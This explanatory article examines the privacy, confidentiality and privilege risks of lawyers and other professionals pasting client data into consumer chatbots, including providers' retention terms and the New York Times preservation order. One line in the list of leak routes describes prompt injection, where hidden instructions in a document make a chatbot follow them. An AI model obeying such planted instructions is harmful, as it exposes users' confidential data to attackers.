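# Privacy Risks When Professionals Put Client Data into Consumer Chatbots

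## What a consumer chatbot is and what professionals owe their clients

A consumer chatbot is a general-purpose AI chat service that someone uses through a free or paid personal account, on terms the provider wrote for individuals. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, and can summarise, translate or redraft almost anything a user types or uploads.

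Lawyers, doctors, social workers, accountants and officials spend much of the working day on those tasks. Their letters, case notes and spreadsheets are full of client data, which is information about an identifiable client, patient or other person that the professional holds only because of their work. When a professional pastes such a document into a consumer chatbot, the text goes to the provider, the company that runs the chatbot.

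Suppose a family solicitor has drafted a two-page letter of advice to a client and finds it too long. The letter contains a child's name and diagnosis and the family's address. The solicitor pastes it into a personal chatbot account, asks for a version half the length, and gets one within seconds.

The solicitor is invented, but a real legal adviser has done much the same. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a British immigration decision that lawyers usually call *Munir*, he told the judges that he had put emails he had drafted for clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded decision letters from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to get summaries. The judges had called him in because he had cited a non-existent case in grounds of appeal.

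### What happens when the solicitor presses enter

When a solicitor submits a prompt, the chatbot sends the text and any attached file over the internet to the provider's servers, which do nearly all the processing. These servers may well be abroad. The Law Society's *Generative AI*, a guide for solicitors in England and Wales, points out that many of these providers are based outside the UK and that client data may leave the country with the prompt.

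On the server, software breaks the letter into tokens, fragments about the size of a syllable or a short word, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The model uses those numbers to calculate a likely next token, adds it to the reply, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If the solicitor then asks for a warmer tone, the software normally sends the model the earlier exchange again along with the new request, because the model itself retains nothing between messages.

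In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, Peter Fields, a barrister who also builds AI tools, explains that the model keeps no copy of a pasted witness statement that a person could open and read. But the software around the model usually saves the whole conversation as chat history, in plain English, so the solicitor can reread it the next day from a phone. That history includes both the original letter and the shortened one.

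Some services also extract details from conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes personalisation features that store names, locations, family members and preferences and use them in future chats. These features could store the child's name too.

### Who signs the contract

People can reach much the same model in several ways, and the contract differs with each.

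A solicitor who uses a free or personal paid account contracts with the provider as an individual. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a user who lives in the UK contracts with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company, and a user in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contracts with OpenAI Ireland Ltd. A paid subscription adds features under the same terms. Anthropic likewise puts its Free, Pro and Max plans under a single set of terms for individuals. Paying does not move a user into a more confidential class of service under these terms. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, addresses this in its 2026 warning notice, *Misuse of AI*. According to Legal Futures' *SRA warns profession over AI misuse amidst investigations*, the regulator thinks that both paid and free tools may lack the safeguards client confidentiality needs.

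Consumer terms also fit professional work badly. An archived European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* defined a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside a trade or profession, but a solicitor shortening a client letter is acting within one. OpenAI has an addendum for people who use its consumer service for business. Under it, California law governs the contract, and OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or twelve months' payments, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. For a free account, the limit is $100. A user that is a business or organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over the use.

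With a business account, the firm is the contracting party. OpenAI's services agreement for organisations names the organisation as the customer, and the firm's administrators get controls over the accounts. The Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines for the use of generative artificial intelligence by the legal profession* treats these "enterprise-grade" products as a separate category from free and paid consumer versions, but warns solicitors never to assume that buying one makes them compliant. If a solicitor opened a personal account with a work email address, OpenAI may move it into the firm's business account, where the firm's administrator can see its contents.

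A third route is the application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send text to another without a chat window. A firm that builds its own tool this way accepts the provider's commercial terms directly. If it instead buys a legal drafting product from a software company that uses the API, its contract is with the software company, which has its own contract with the model's provider, and the letter passes through both companies. The Law Society adds that the underlying technology company may also receive metadata such as file names and document authorship.

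Finally, the firm can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on a computer in the office. The firm accepts a licence but uses no service provider, and the letter stays on the machine. Natalie Le, a director at the Australian privacy regulator, notes that systems on an organisation's own premises may carry less privacy risk because using them discloses nothing to another entity.

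### What the solicitor owes the client

Three bodies of rules cover the letter, and they overlap without matching.

European and UK data protection law protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It gives stricter protection to "special categories", including health, ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion and sexual orientation. Other countries' laws have similar lists and tend to call such data "sensitive". The child's name and the address are personal data, and the diagnosis is health data, which is a special category.

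Professional confidentiality comes from the rules of the profession and the relationship with the client, and it covers more than personal data. Company accounts, for example, can be confidential even if they contain no personal details. The Law Society of Ireland says a solicitor's duty extends to all communications with present and former clients, and even to the fact that someone is a client. The duty also binds the solicitor's staff. Doctors, accountants and social workers owe comparable duties under their own codes. The Law Society accepts, however, that firms must give IT contractors and professional advisers limited access to client data. Whether a solicitor breaks the duty by letting another company handle client data therefore depends largely on what that company has agreed to do, and not do, with it.

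Legal privilege is narrower and stronger. It entitles a client to withhold certain confidential communications from an opponent or a court. The law firm briefing *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) describes its two forms in English law. Legal advice privilege, which covers the solicitor's letter, protects confidential communications between lawyer and client made to give or receive legal advice. Litigation privilege protects confidential communications with third parties if their dominant purpose is to get information or advice for a court case that is under way or reasonably in prospect.

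In *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, the Chancellor of the High Court gave one reason for privilege: it is fair to say that ignorance of the law is no excuse only if everyone has some way to find out what the law is. The Chancellor also stressed that a communication must be confidential to be privileged, and that the privilege belongs to the client. Most other professions have no such privilege, and in 2013 the UK Supreme Court declined to extend the common-law privilege to tax accountants. Courts have only begun to consider whether pasting a privileged letter into a chatbot forfeits the protection.

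### Why the client carries the risk

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that individuals must accept a service's terms before they can use it. The solicitor accepted them, but the client and the child did not, and they probably don't know that the conversation exists.

Everyone who uses ChatGPT under the European terms promises OpenAI that they have all the rights and permissions needed to supply the text they enter. In the example, the solicitor makes that promise about a child's diagnosis. The controls for opting the conversation out of training and for deleting it are in the solicitor's account. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) is written for people who use its services. Anthropic publishes a separate policy for people who are not users, but a client who doesn't know about the upload would have no reason to look for it.

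The harm can also go beyond exposure. Le gives a fictional case based on a real breach notification to the Australian regulator. An employee of a car insurer uploaded a customer's financial hardship application, including health and family details, to ChatGPT for a summary. The summary played down important parts of the application, and the insurer relied on it when rejecting the customer's request. The customer, who had never agreed to the upload, suffered financial loss and distress.

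### Where the letter could go

After the solicitor presses enter, the letter could leave the solicitor's control at several points, some much more likely than others.

- Someone else could open the chat history on a phone or laptop where the account is still signed in.
- The provider holds the letter on its servers, possibly in another country, and its staff or contractors could read it. OpenAI uses both automated systems and human review to find content that breaks its rules.
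- The provider could train a later model on it. King and colleagues examined the policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.
- A memory feature could bring a detail from the letter into a later conversation about something else.
- The solicitor could create a link to share the chat with a colleague, and the link could travel further. OpenAI at one time exposed shared chats to search engines, and withdrew the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon did the same with the user's name removed, which would do nothing for a child named in the text.
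- Web search or another connected service could pass part of the text to a further company with terms of its own.
- A court or public authority could order the provider to preserve the conversation or hand it over.
- A thief could break into the account or the provider's systems. A variant is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page so that a chatbot processing it follows them.

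### "Open source", "open" and "public"

Official writing on this subject repeatedly misuses the term "open source". In *Munir* the Upper Tribunal warned lawyers about putting confidential documents into "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT", and recommended "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot instead. Software is open source when its developer has published the code under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and reuse it. ChatGPT is proprietary, and OpenAI generally forbids users even to try to discover the source code. Peter Lee, a solicitor writing in the Law Society Gazette, advises reading the tribunal's phrase as "public/consumer AI tools", which is surely what the judges meant.

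The contrast with Copilot doesn't work as a point about technology either. The Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), guidance for barristers in England and Wales, notes that Copilot itself uses OpenAI's technology. Fields argues that the contract is what separates the business version of Copilot from a public chatbot, since the document goes outside the firm in both cases. "Copilot" is also the name of more than one product, and the consumer chatbots that King and colleagues studied include a Copilot. A solicitor who relied on the tribunal's wording could paste the letter into a personal Copilot account and mistakenly believe that this was safe.

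The tribunal's wording may draw on the first official guidance for judges in England and Wales, from December 2023, which called several chatbots "open in nature", according to Popular Science's *New UK guidelines for judges using AI chatbots are a mess*. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), uses "public AI chatbot". Tom Whittaker, in *AI and privilege*, takes the difference between that phrase and the tribunal's as a sign that people may understand the systems themselves differently.

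Read literally, the tribunal's version would mislead lawyers. It would discourage them from using a downloaded open-weight model on an office computer, which sends the letter to nobody, and reassure them about any free chatbot whose code is secret. "Public" is the better word, but it can also mislead. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world. That is a sensible precaution for judges, but "public" here means that anyone may sign up. A high-street bank is also open to the public, but strangers can't read its customers' statements.

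## Four views on entering client data into a chatbot

Regulators, judges, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the solicitor may paste the letter. Some say client data should never go into a consumer chatbot. Others see the chatbot as another cloud service, which a careful professional can use much as they use webmail. Many say it depends on the type of account, and will accept a business account on proper terms. A smaller group has little faith in providers' promises and wants technology that stops the provider reading the text. These views overlap, since several of the bodies that want client data kept out of free chatbots will accept it in a business product.

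### Never in a consumer chatbot

OVIC, the public-sector privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, takes one of the strictest positions. In *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), it says public bodies should make sure that staff and contractors enter no personal information into tools such as the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It thinks entering such information will probably breach the state's privacy principles. Staff may enter other official information only if it is already public or the organisation has approved its release. If an employee breaks these rules, OVIC expects the organisation to report it.

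On this view, the damage happens when the data is sent. OVIC gives the example of an employee assessing whether a prisoner should get parole. The employee enters the prisoner's details into a public chatbot and passes on its recommendation to refuse. A supervisor spots the faulty reasoning and rewrites the report, so the chatbot's advice does the prisoner no harm. OVIC still counts this as an unauthorised disclosure, because the details went to the company that owns the tool. It also holds that a user who switches off training or chat history has still disclosed the information, and that someone without authority may still access it.

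*Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator, distinguishes between using personal information and disclosing it. An organisation uses information while it keeps effective control of it, and discloses it once outsiders have access and the organisation no longer has that control. So an insurer whose staff type a customer's claim into a public chatbot has disclosed the claim to the chatbot's owners. To do that lawfully, the insurer would normally need the customer's consent, or would have to show that the disclosure served the purpose for which it collected the data or a related purpose the customer would reasonably have expected. OAIC reads purposes narrowly and doubts that customers expect such disclosures unless the company told them. It is slightly less strict than OVIC,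 recommending, as best practice, that organisations keep personal information out of public chatbots.

English judges have arrived at much the same rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wants judges to assume that anything they enter is disclosed, even with chat history off. One of its reasons is that public chatbots remember every question and can draw on it when answering other people. That claim is contested, but the view doesn't depend on it. If the wrong is giving a client's letter to a company that has no duty to the client, it doesn't matter whether a stranger ever sees it. The Upper Tribunal went further in *Munir* and equated pasting client letters into ChatGPT with placing them on the internet.

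Osborne Clarke sets out an argument from patent law for a strict rule, without fully endorsing it. In patent law, information becomes public as soon as someone communicates it to even one member of the public who is free to use it, while information passed on in confidence stays private. A provider that receives the solicitor's letter with no restriction on further use is much like that member of the public. Some users will have limited what the provider may do through their settings, but Osborne Clarke thinks courts could still prefer a bright-line rule because it is simpler.

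### One more cloud service

Lawyers faced a similar worry when firms began to store files on servers owned by Microsoft, Google or Amazon, and people asked whether privileged documents could stay privileged there. According to Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026), the question gradually became whether the lawyer had taken reasonable care, bound the vendor to confidentiality and kept control of the client's information. Online legal research raised the same problem but drew less attention. A lawyer's searches can reveal a whole strategy, yet courts did not hold that searching the legal databases Westlaw or Lexis gave up privilege.

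Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that chatbots deserve the same treatment. They are responding to *Heppner*, in which a New York federal judge held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect and disclose them. Curl and Kshirsagar accept the result, since Claude is not a lawyer and no lawyer had told the defendant to use it, but they object to the reasoning about the privacy policy.

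Curl and Kshirsagar point out that Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology products have similar terms. If such terms destroy confidentiality, then a client who drafts a note to a lawyer in an ordinary online word processor may have lost it too, and hardly anyone believes that. Courts in comparable cases have asked what the user reasonably expected. New Jersey's Supreme Court, for example, held that an employee who read personal email on a work computer kept privilege despite the employer's monitoring policy. Curl and Kshirsagar also think it is a fiction to treat typing to a chatbot as telling somebody a secret while treating an upload to a document platform as mere storage, when the same company may run both on the same system.

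They concede one possible difference, that some providers train on what users enter. They say it is an open question whether a model discloses a document by memorising it.

Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, had taken a similar position the year before in Bloomberg Law's *No, Generative AI Didn’t Just Kill the Attorney-Client Privilege* (2025). Perlin argues that a lawyer does not automatically give up the client's privilege by using a third party's technology, but does forfeit it by failing to take reasonable precautions. Perlin's example of carelessness is the shared ChatGPT conversations that turned up in Google searches. Advocate Magazine's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* compares chatbots to tools that correct spelling or predict the next phrase, which also send the user's text to a remote server, where a machine-learning model processes it.

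English law may allow this view. The Upper Tribunal's decisions do not bind the High Court, and Osborne Clarke thinks the High Court might distinguish between posting a document on the internet and typing it into an AI tool.

Under this view, the solicitor would opt out of training, remove names, never share the chat by link, and otherwise treat the service like webmail. Neither Perlin nor Curl and Kshirsagar goes that far. Curl and Kshirsagar require the AI service to have the same protections as the cloud services lawyers already use, and it is debatable whether a free account does. An article in the National Law Review warns that changing the privacy settings or paying for the service does not necessarily keep chats from an opponent in litigation. Even so, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges to disable chat history where they can, because this should prevent the chats from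 being used for training and lead to their deletion after 30 days.

### The account decides

The barrister Peter Fields accepts the comparison with cloud storage, but only for accounts with the right terms. He rejects two popular defences of uploading. The first is that the software turns a document into numbers that nobody can read, but he reports that researchers at Cornell have reconstructed text from such numbers and recovered names, dates and financial details from corporate emails and medical records. The second is that a single document is lost among the billions used in training. Fields thinks this describes training broadly fairly but is irrelevant, because the disclosure took place when the lawyer sent the document to the provider on the provider's terms.

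Up to this point, Fields's view resembles the Victorian regulator's, but he reaches a different conclusion when the terms protect the data. Under the enterprise terms for Copilot, as Fields describes them, Microsoft may not retain the data, train on it or let people review it. He argues that processing under a binding duty of confidence is not disclosure, which is consistent with patent law's exception for information passed on in confidence. The data could still be stolen, but exposure to theft has never counted as a waiver of privilege, and firms already accept that risk whenever they store a file in the cloud.

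Fields suggests that barristers check whether a product's provider reserves the right to let a human see the data, whether for training, safety review or sharing with others. If it does, Fields says they should not enter confidential material, and that deleting the conversation afterwards does not solve the problem.

Providers make the same distinction between their products. According to *Proceed with caution* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, enterprise customers generally keep their rights in the data, get a promise that the provider won't use it to train models for others, and usually have more control over retention and access.

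The judiciary of England and Wales has acted on this view while telling judges to keep confidential material out of public chatbots. In the 2026 speech on privilege that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published, the Chancellor of the High Court said that judges now have two AI systems the judiciary considers secure, a form of Microsoft Copilot and a system that the courts service and the Ministry of Justice developed in-house. The Chancellor uses Copilot to check finished judgments for internal inconsistencies. Other judges use AI to help anonymise family judgments, and some found that it picked out identifying combinations of details they might have missed. The Chancellor also found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system to advise a client could affect the client's privilege.

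Regulators who accept business accounts tend to attach conditions. OVIC covers these accounts in separate guidance, *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026). In the March 2025 version, OVIC warned that such tools may magnify existing privacy and security risks and create new ones, and told organisations to improve their practices before adopting them. Le, writing later for the national regulator, is somewhat less strict than its October 2024 guidance. Le says organisations now have more choice and control, and may be able to deal with the risks provided they actively manage the settings, stop the provider training on their data and restrict retention where possible.

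### Only technical guarantees

A contract protects client data only as long as the provider honors it, no court overrides it and nobody steals the data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, give reasons to doubt providers' promises, at least those made to individuals. The two computer scientists reviewed the policies that several large providers had in September 2025.

That month Anthropic ended its policy of training on individuals' chats only if they had reported the material to the company. Users now had to opt out of training by 28 September, and the company extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who didn't. A solicitor who had chosen Claude for its earlier policy would have needed to notice the change and act on it.

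The privacy settings also have exceptions. OpenAI reserved the right to train on an entire conversation if the user rated an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user had opted out of training. The solicitor who opts out but gives the shortened letter a thumbs up may therefore have allowed OpenAI to train on the child's diagnosis. ChatGPT's "temporary" chats stayed on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted.

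Mireshghallah and Li therefore want more protection in place before the text leaves the user's machine. One option is to run the whole model locally, and they report that phones could already run small models acceptably. Another is to have a small local model find and remove personal details before a larger model elsewhere processes the text. They describe a browser extension, Rescriber, that did this about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A third option is homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on scrambled text without unscrambling it and would leave the provider with no readable chats to lose or hand over.

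Mireshghallah and Li acknowledge that such methods can reduce performance and convenience, sometimes prohibitively, and that a provider that can't see how people use its model will find it harder to spot abuse. They expect most people to keep using central services. They also don't think technology is enough without changes in law and design, so "only technical guarantees will do" slightly overstates their position. One of their findings supports the other side, because the preservation order exempted business customers with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing.

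Like Le, Australia's national privacy regulator, the OAIC, sees a privacy advantage in systems on an organisation's own premises, but it doesn't insist on them. Fields would presumably answer that the law requires confidentiality but has never required impregnable storage.

### The case against flat bans

People with quite different views of the technology worry about simply banning it, partly because staff might keep using it in secret. *ChatGPT does not know your client* (Fatchett, 2026) describes employees of financial planning firms who use AI to summarise meetings and draft reports recommending products to clients. Fatchett says many of them mean well and are trying to save time. If so, a ban alone leaves them with the same motive and gives them a reason to hide what they do.

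In Le's fictional case, an employee uploaded the hardship application even though the car insurer had already prohibited staff from uploading personal information and had software to detect such uploads. Mireshghallah and Li make the related point that expecting individuals to censor what they type is unrealistic, because doing so makes the service much less useful.

A firm's options also depend on its budget. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*, many larger law firms have bespoke or adapted systems, while many smaller ones have resorted to free online tools. A small firm that bans those tools and can't afford a replacement has to work without AI. The immigration adviser in *Munir* chose to do this, telling staff not to use AI of any kind for the firm's work. The judges had not required such a broad ban, and in the same decision they called the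 use of legal AI programs by properly trained professionals a step forward.

The worry also concerns clients. Curl and Kshirsagar list prices for the human help that AI can partly replace when people prepare to see a lawyer: $50 to $150 an hour for a legal interpreter, $100 to $200 for a paralegal to organise documents, and $300 to $500 for a forensic accountant. Perlin advises people who want both AI and confidentiality to hire a lawyer who can use the tools more safely. Curl and Kshirsagar reply that this leaves out those who cannot pay. The Chancellor doubts that public chatbots preserve confidentiality, but has also found that people without lawyers who use AI quite often present their cases more clearly than expected.

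Defenders of a strict rule reply that they never proposed a ban alone. OVIC expects organisations to train staff and tell them which tools they may use, and OAIC says that any prohibition needs robust training and auditing. Both also leave room for business products. The disagreement is then about how much an approved tool and some training will change what people do when the free chatbot is quicker.

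The table sets out how each view, in its usual form, answers the questions in dispute.

| Question | Never in a consumer chatbot | One more cloud service | The account decides | Only technical guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the provider keep the text? | Perhaps indefinitely | For a limited time, with the right settings | As long as the contract allows | Often longer than the settings suggest |
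| Can it resurface? | Assume so | Unlikely with training off | Not if the contract rules out training | Possibly, if the provider ever holds it |
| How does it leak? | Sending it is already a disclosure | Mostly through carelessness, such as shared links | Through terms that allow human review or sharing | Through breaches, court orders and changed policies |
| What does the law say? | Sending it is probably unlawful | Reasonable care preserves confidentiality | Processing under a duty of confidence is not disclosure | Legal protection fails if a court can order the text produced |
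| Does removing names work? | Not reliably, since others may re-identify people | Yes, as one sensible precaution | It helps, but the terms matter more | Best done on the user's own device |
| Do contracts hold? | Consumer terms leave the client without control | Well enough, as with email | Yes, if the organisation checks and manages them | Only until a provider, court or thief gets round them |
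| Do staff obey bans? | They can, with training and audits | Not reliably, and clients lose useful help | More readily with an approved tool to hand | Self-censorship is unrealistic, so build in protection |

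## How long providers keep conversations and who can read them

The four views assume different things about what a provider does with the letter after returning the shortened version. Providers' privacy policies cover part of this, and a copyright case in New York has revealed much more.

### What six providers' policies allowed

King and colleagues at Stanford read the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They began with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to narrower ones. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to find documents that appear only at sign-up or in the settings. This gave them 28 documents, including six from OpenAI, four of which were help pages.

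The team labelled the documents by hand because they thought language models were too unreliable for the task. Most of their categories came from California's consumer privacy law. They took others from European law and created some of their own for practices specific to chatbots. A second researcher checked each person's labels.

The researchers' best-known finding is that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, but the evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the rest. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that the company might review and keep users' interactions to improve its AI models. They counted Anthropic among the six only because they included a change it announced in August 2025, after their cut-off.

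King and colleagues classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as deleting them after a time. But they concluded that all six, including those with deletion schedules, appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

How a solicitor enters a letter could affect whether it is used for training. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, while Google's terms allowed training on them. Microsoft was also the only company that described removing names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training on them. Under Microsoft's terms, a letter attached to a Copilot chat stayed out of training, but the same letter pasted into the chat could be used, with any identifiers Microsoft detected removed.

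This evidence comes from the companies' written policies, which may differ from their practices. The researchers read those policies with American users in mind and warn that such policies change often.

### Consumer terms, provider by provider

The table gives consumer terms for five chatbots and the date each entry applies to. Most entries come from King and colleagues. ChatGPT's deletion rule comes from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and its feedback rule from Mireshghallah and Li's review of September 2025. Claude's exceptions come from Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), a note for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms. Several entries are more than a year old, so anyone relying on one should check it against the provider's live page.

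| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default? | Opt-out | How long the provider keeps chats | Flagged content and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes (May 2025) | Yes, in settings (June 2025) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days more, or longer for legal or security reasons (June 2025) | Rating an answer could release the whole conversation for training despite an opt-out (September 2025) |
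| Claude | Yes (September 2025) | Yes (September 2025) | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training (September 2025) | Anthropic may still process flagged chats and feedback after an opt-out (September 2025) |
| Gemini | Yes (May 2025) | Unclear (May 2025) | 18 months, which users can change to three or 36 (May 2025) | Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for three years (May 2025) |
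| Copilot | Yes (May 2025) | Yes (May 2025) | For a limited period (May 2025) | No stated rule on training from feedback (May 2025) |
| Meta AI | Yes (May 2025) | No clear route (May 2025) | As long as Meta thinks it needs them (May 2025) | No stated rule on training from feedback (May 2025) |

Gemini's opt-out is "unclear" because King and colleagues list an opt-out for Google in their summary table but write elsewhere that Google offered no clear way to opt out.

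OpenAI's 30-day retention period begins only when the user deletes the chat, so if a solicitor never does, the letter stays on OpenAI's servers for years. Google's 18-month period runs without any action by the user, but if a human reviewer sees the letter, Google keeps that copy for three years. Google detaches the copy from the user's account, but this does not remove the names from the text.

An opt-out also applies only to future training. King and colleagues note that a company may keep benefiting from a deleted chat through models it has already trained. Whether such a model could repeat the letter is a separate question of memorisation.

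### Anthropic's change of terms

In September 2025, Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out training on users' chats. The training setting also determines whether the company keeps a chat for 30 days or five years. According to Wheeler, the company emailed users about the main changes and justified its use of data partly by its interest in ensuring that AI benefits society.

If a solicitor pasted the letter into a personal Claude account in October 2025, left the training setting at its default and never deleted the chat, Anthropic could still hold the child's diagnosis in October 2030. Switching training off does not stop Anthropic from processing conversations that its systems flag for safety review or that the user reports through the feedback buttons. A family solicitor's letters may well describe violence or abuse, so the systems could flag one by mistake, though how often this happens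 is unknown.

### What memory adds and temporary chats remove

By 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered memory features. King and colleagues found that Microsoft and OpenAI had them on by default. ChatGPT could draw on memories when writing the queries it sends to outside search companies. A search about something else might therefore send a detail from the family's letter to a company the solicitor has never heard of.

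The programmer Simon Willison saw a harmless example of ChatGPT drawing on earlier chats. He gave it a photograph of a dog and asked it to put the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he had not asked for.

ChatGPT users can inspect some of what the service has gathered about them. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, Schneier (2025) passes on a prompt that gets ChatGPT to print its running summary of a user, if the user has a paid plan and has let the service refer to past chats. The summary has headings for past conversation topics and for "Helpful User Insights". A solicitor who has pasted in client letters for a year could find clients' affairs under either heading. The summary is separate from the chats, so deleting a chat that contains a letter may not remove what the service noted from it, and the solicitor would need to check both.

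Temporary chats stay out of the user's history but remain on OpenAI's servers for a while. In May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers told a court that the company keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days so that it can go back to it. Using a temporary chat therefore keeps client data from being stored for years, but a reviewer or a court could still read it during the first month.

### The order to keep deleted chats

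The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied the newspaper's articles to train models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them for users. Several other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted records of ChatGPT's output to show how often it reproduced their work, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of those records.

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. OpenAI answered that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all model output that it would normally have deleted, and to store it separately, until further notice. This was a legal hold, a duty to preserve data for a court case even if it would normally be deleted. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI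 slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats as well as text that paying customers sent through the API.

OpenAI said in June that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers who had no zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and the judge had confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded. Team, which OpenAI later renamed Business, was a product for organisations, and a small law firm could easily have chosen it over a free account to protect confidentiality. The firm's deleted chats would still have fallen under the order.

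OpenAI said it stored the preserved material separately and that only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open it, to meet legal obligations. It appealed, and its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It kept what it called limited historical data from April to September of that year, which the Times still wanted preserved. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

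### The letter deleted in June 2025

Suppose the solicitor pasted the letter into a free ChatGPT account on 10 June 2025 and deleted the chat on 11 June. The chat would have disappeared from the account immediately, and OpenAI would normally have erased its own copy by about 11 July. The order required OpenAI to keep that copy, and nothing in the account would have shown this.

After 26 September, OpenAI was free to erase the letter because the solicitor was in the UK, but it gave no date for doing so. If a lawyer in New York had done the same thing on the same day, the chat could have stayed in the historical store. If the solicitor's firm had used ChatGPT Enterprise, the order would never have covered the letter, and the 30-day rule would have applied.

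In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided that this would be hard, and went on deleting chats. If so, OpenAI may have deleted the letter on schedule in July 2025 after all, and breaching the order would have protected the family's privacy better than complying with it. Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that how and whether OpenAI had complied was still an open issue. In any case, the solicitor could not have given the family a reliable date for the deletion of the last copy.

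### The fight over 20 million conversations

Handing chats to an opponent is a separate step from preserving them. OpenAI says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, then agreed to start with the 20 million that OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these as a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The selection excludes business and API customers, and the solicitor's letter of June 2025 falls outside its date range.

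OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. It wanted to search the chats itself and supply only those that might contain the publishers' text. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats after removing names and other identifying details.

A week later, OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to the court that almost none of the material was relevant. It cited the publishers' own estimate that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million sampled conversations, or 200 to 1,200, would contain anything useful to them. OpenAI also argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

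The comparison has some force, but lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) were mostly unimpressed. A protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it, confined the chats to the publishers' outside lawyers and experts. Ryan Kriger, a former lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, could not imagine those lawyers trying to identify the users. Kriger also thought a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, said the publishers wanted to analyse the chats and nobody was proposing to publish them.

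Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he also upheld Wang's rejection of OpenAI's plan to search the chats itself. Stein found the privacy interest in the chats weaker than in the secretly recorded phone calls in an earlier case, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" the chats to OpenAI. This reasoning fits users who typed in their own secrets, but it applies poorly to the family, whose information the solicitor disclosed without their knowledge.

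OpenAI had delivered the sample on 15 December, after an AI tool blacked out words and phrases in more than 19 billion places, or around a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and on 22 January 2026 OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, which left the people named in those chats less protected. News Plaintiffs complain that the second version still has many redactions. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that its access controls are meant to stop the Times copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant.

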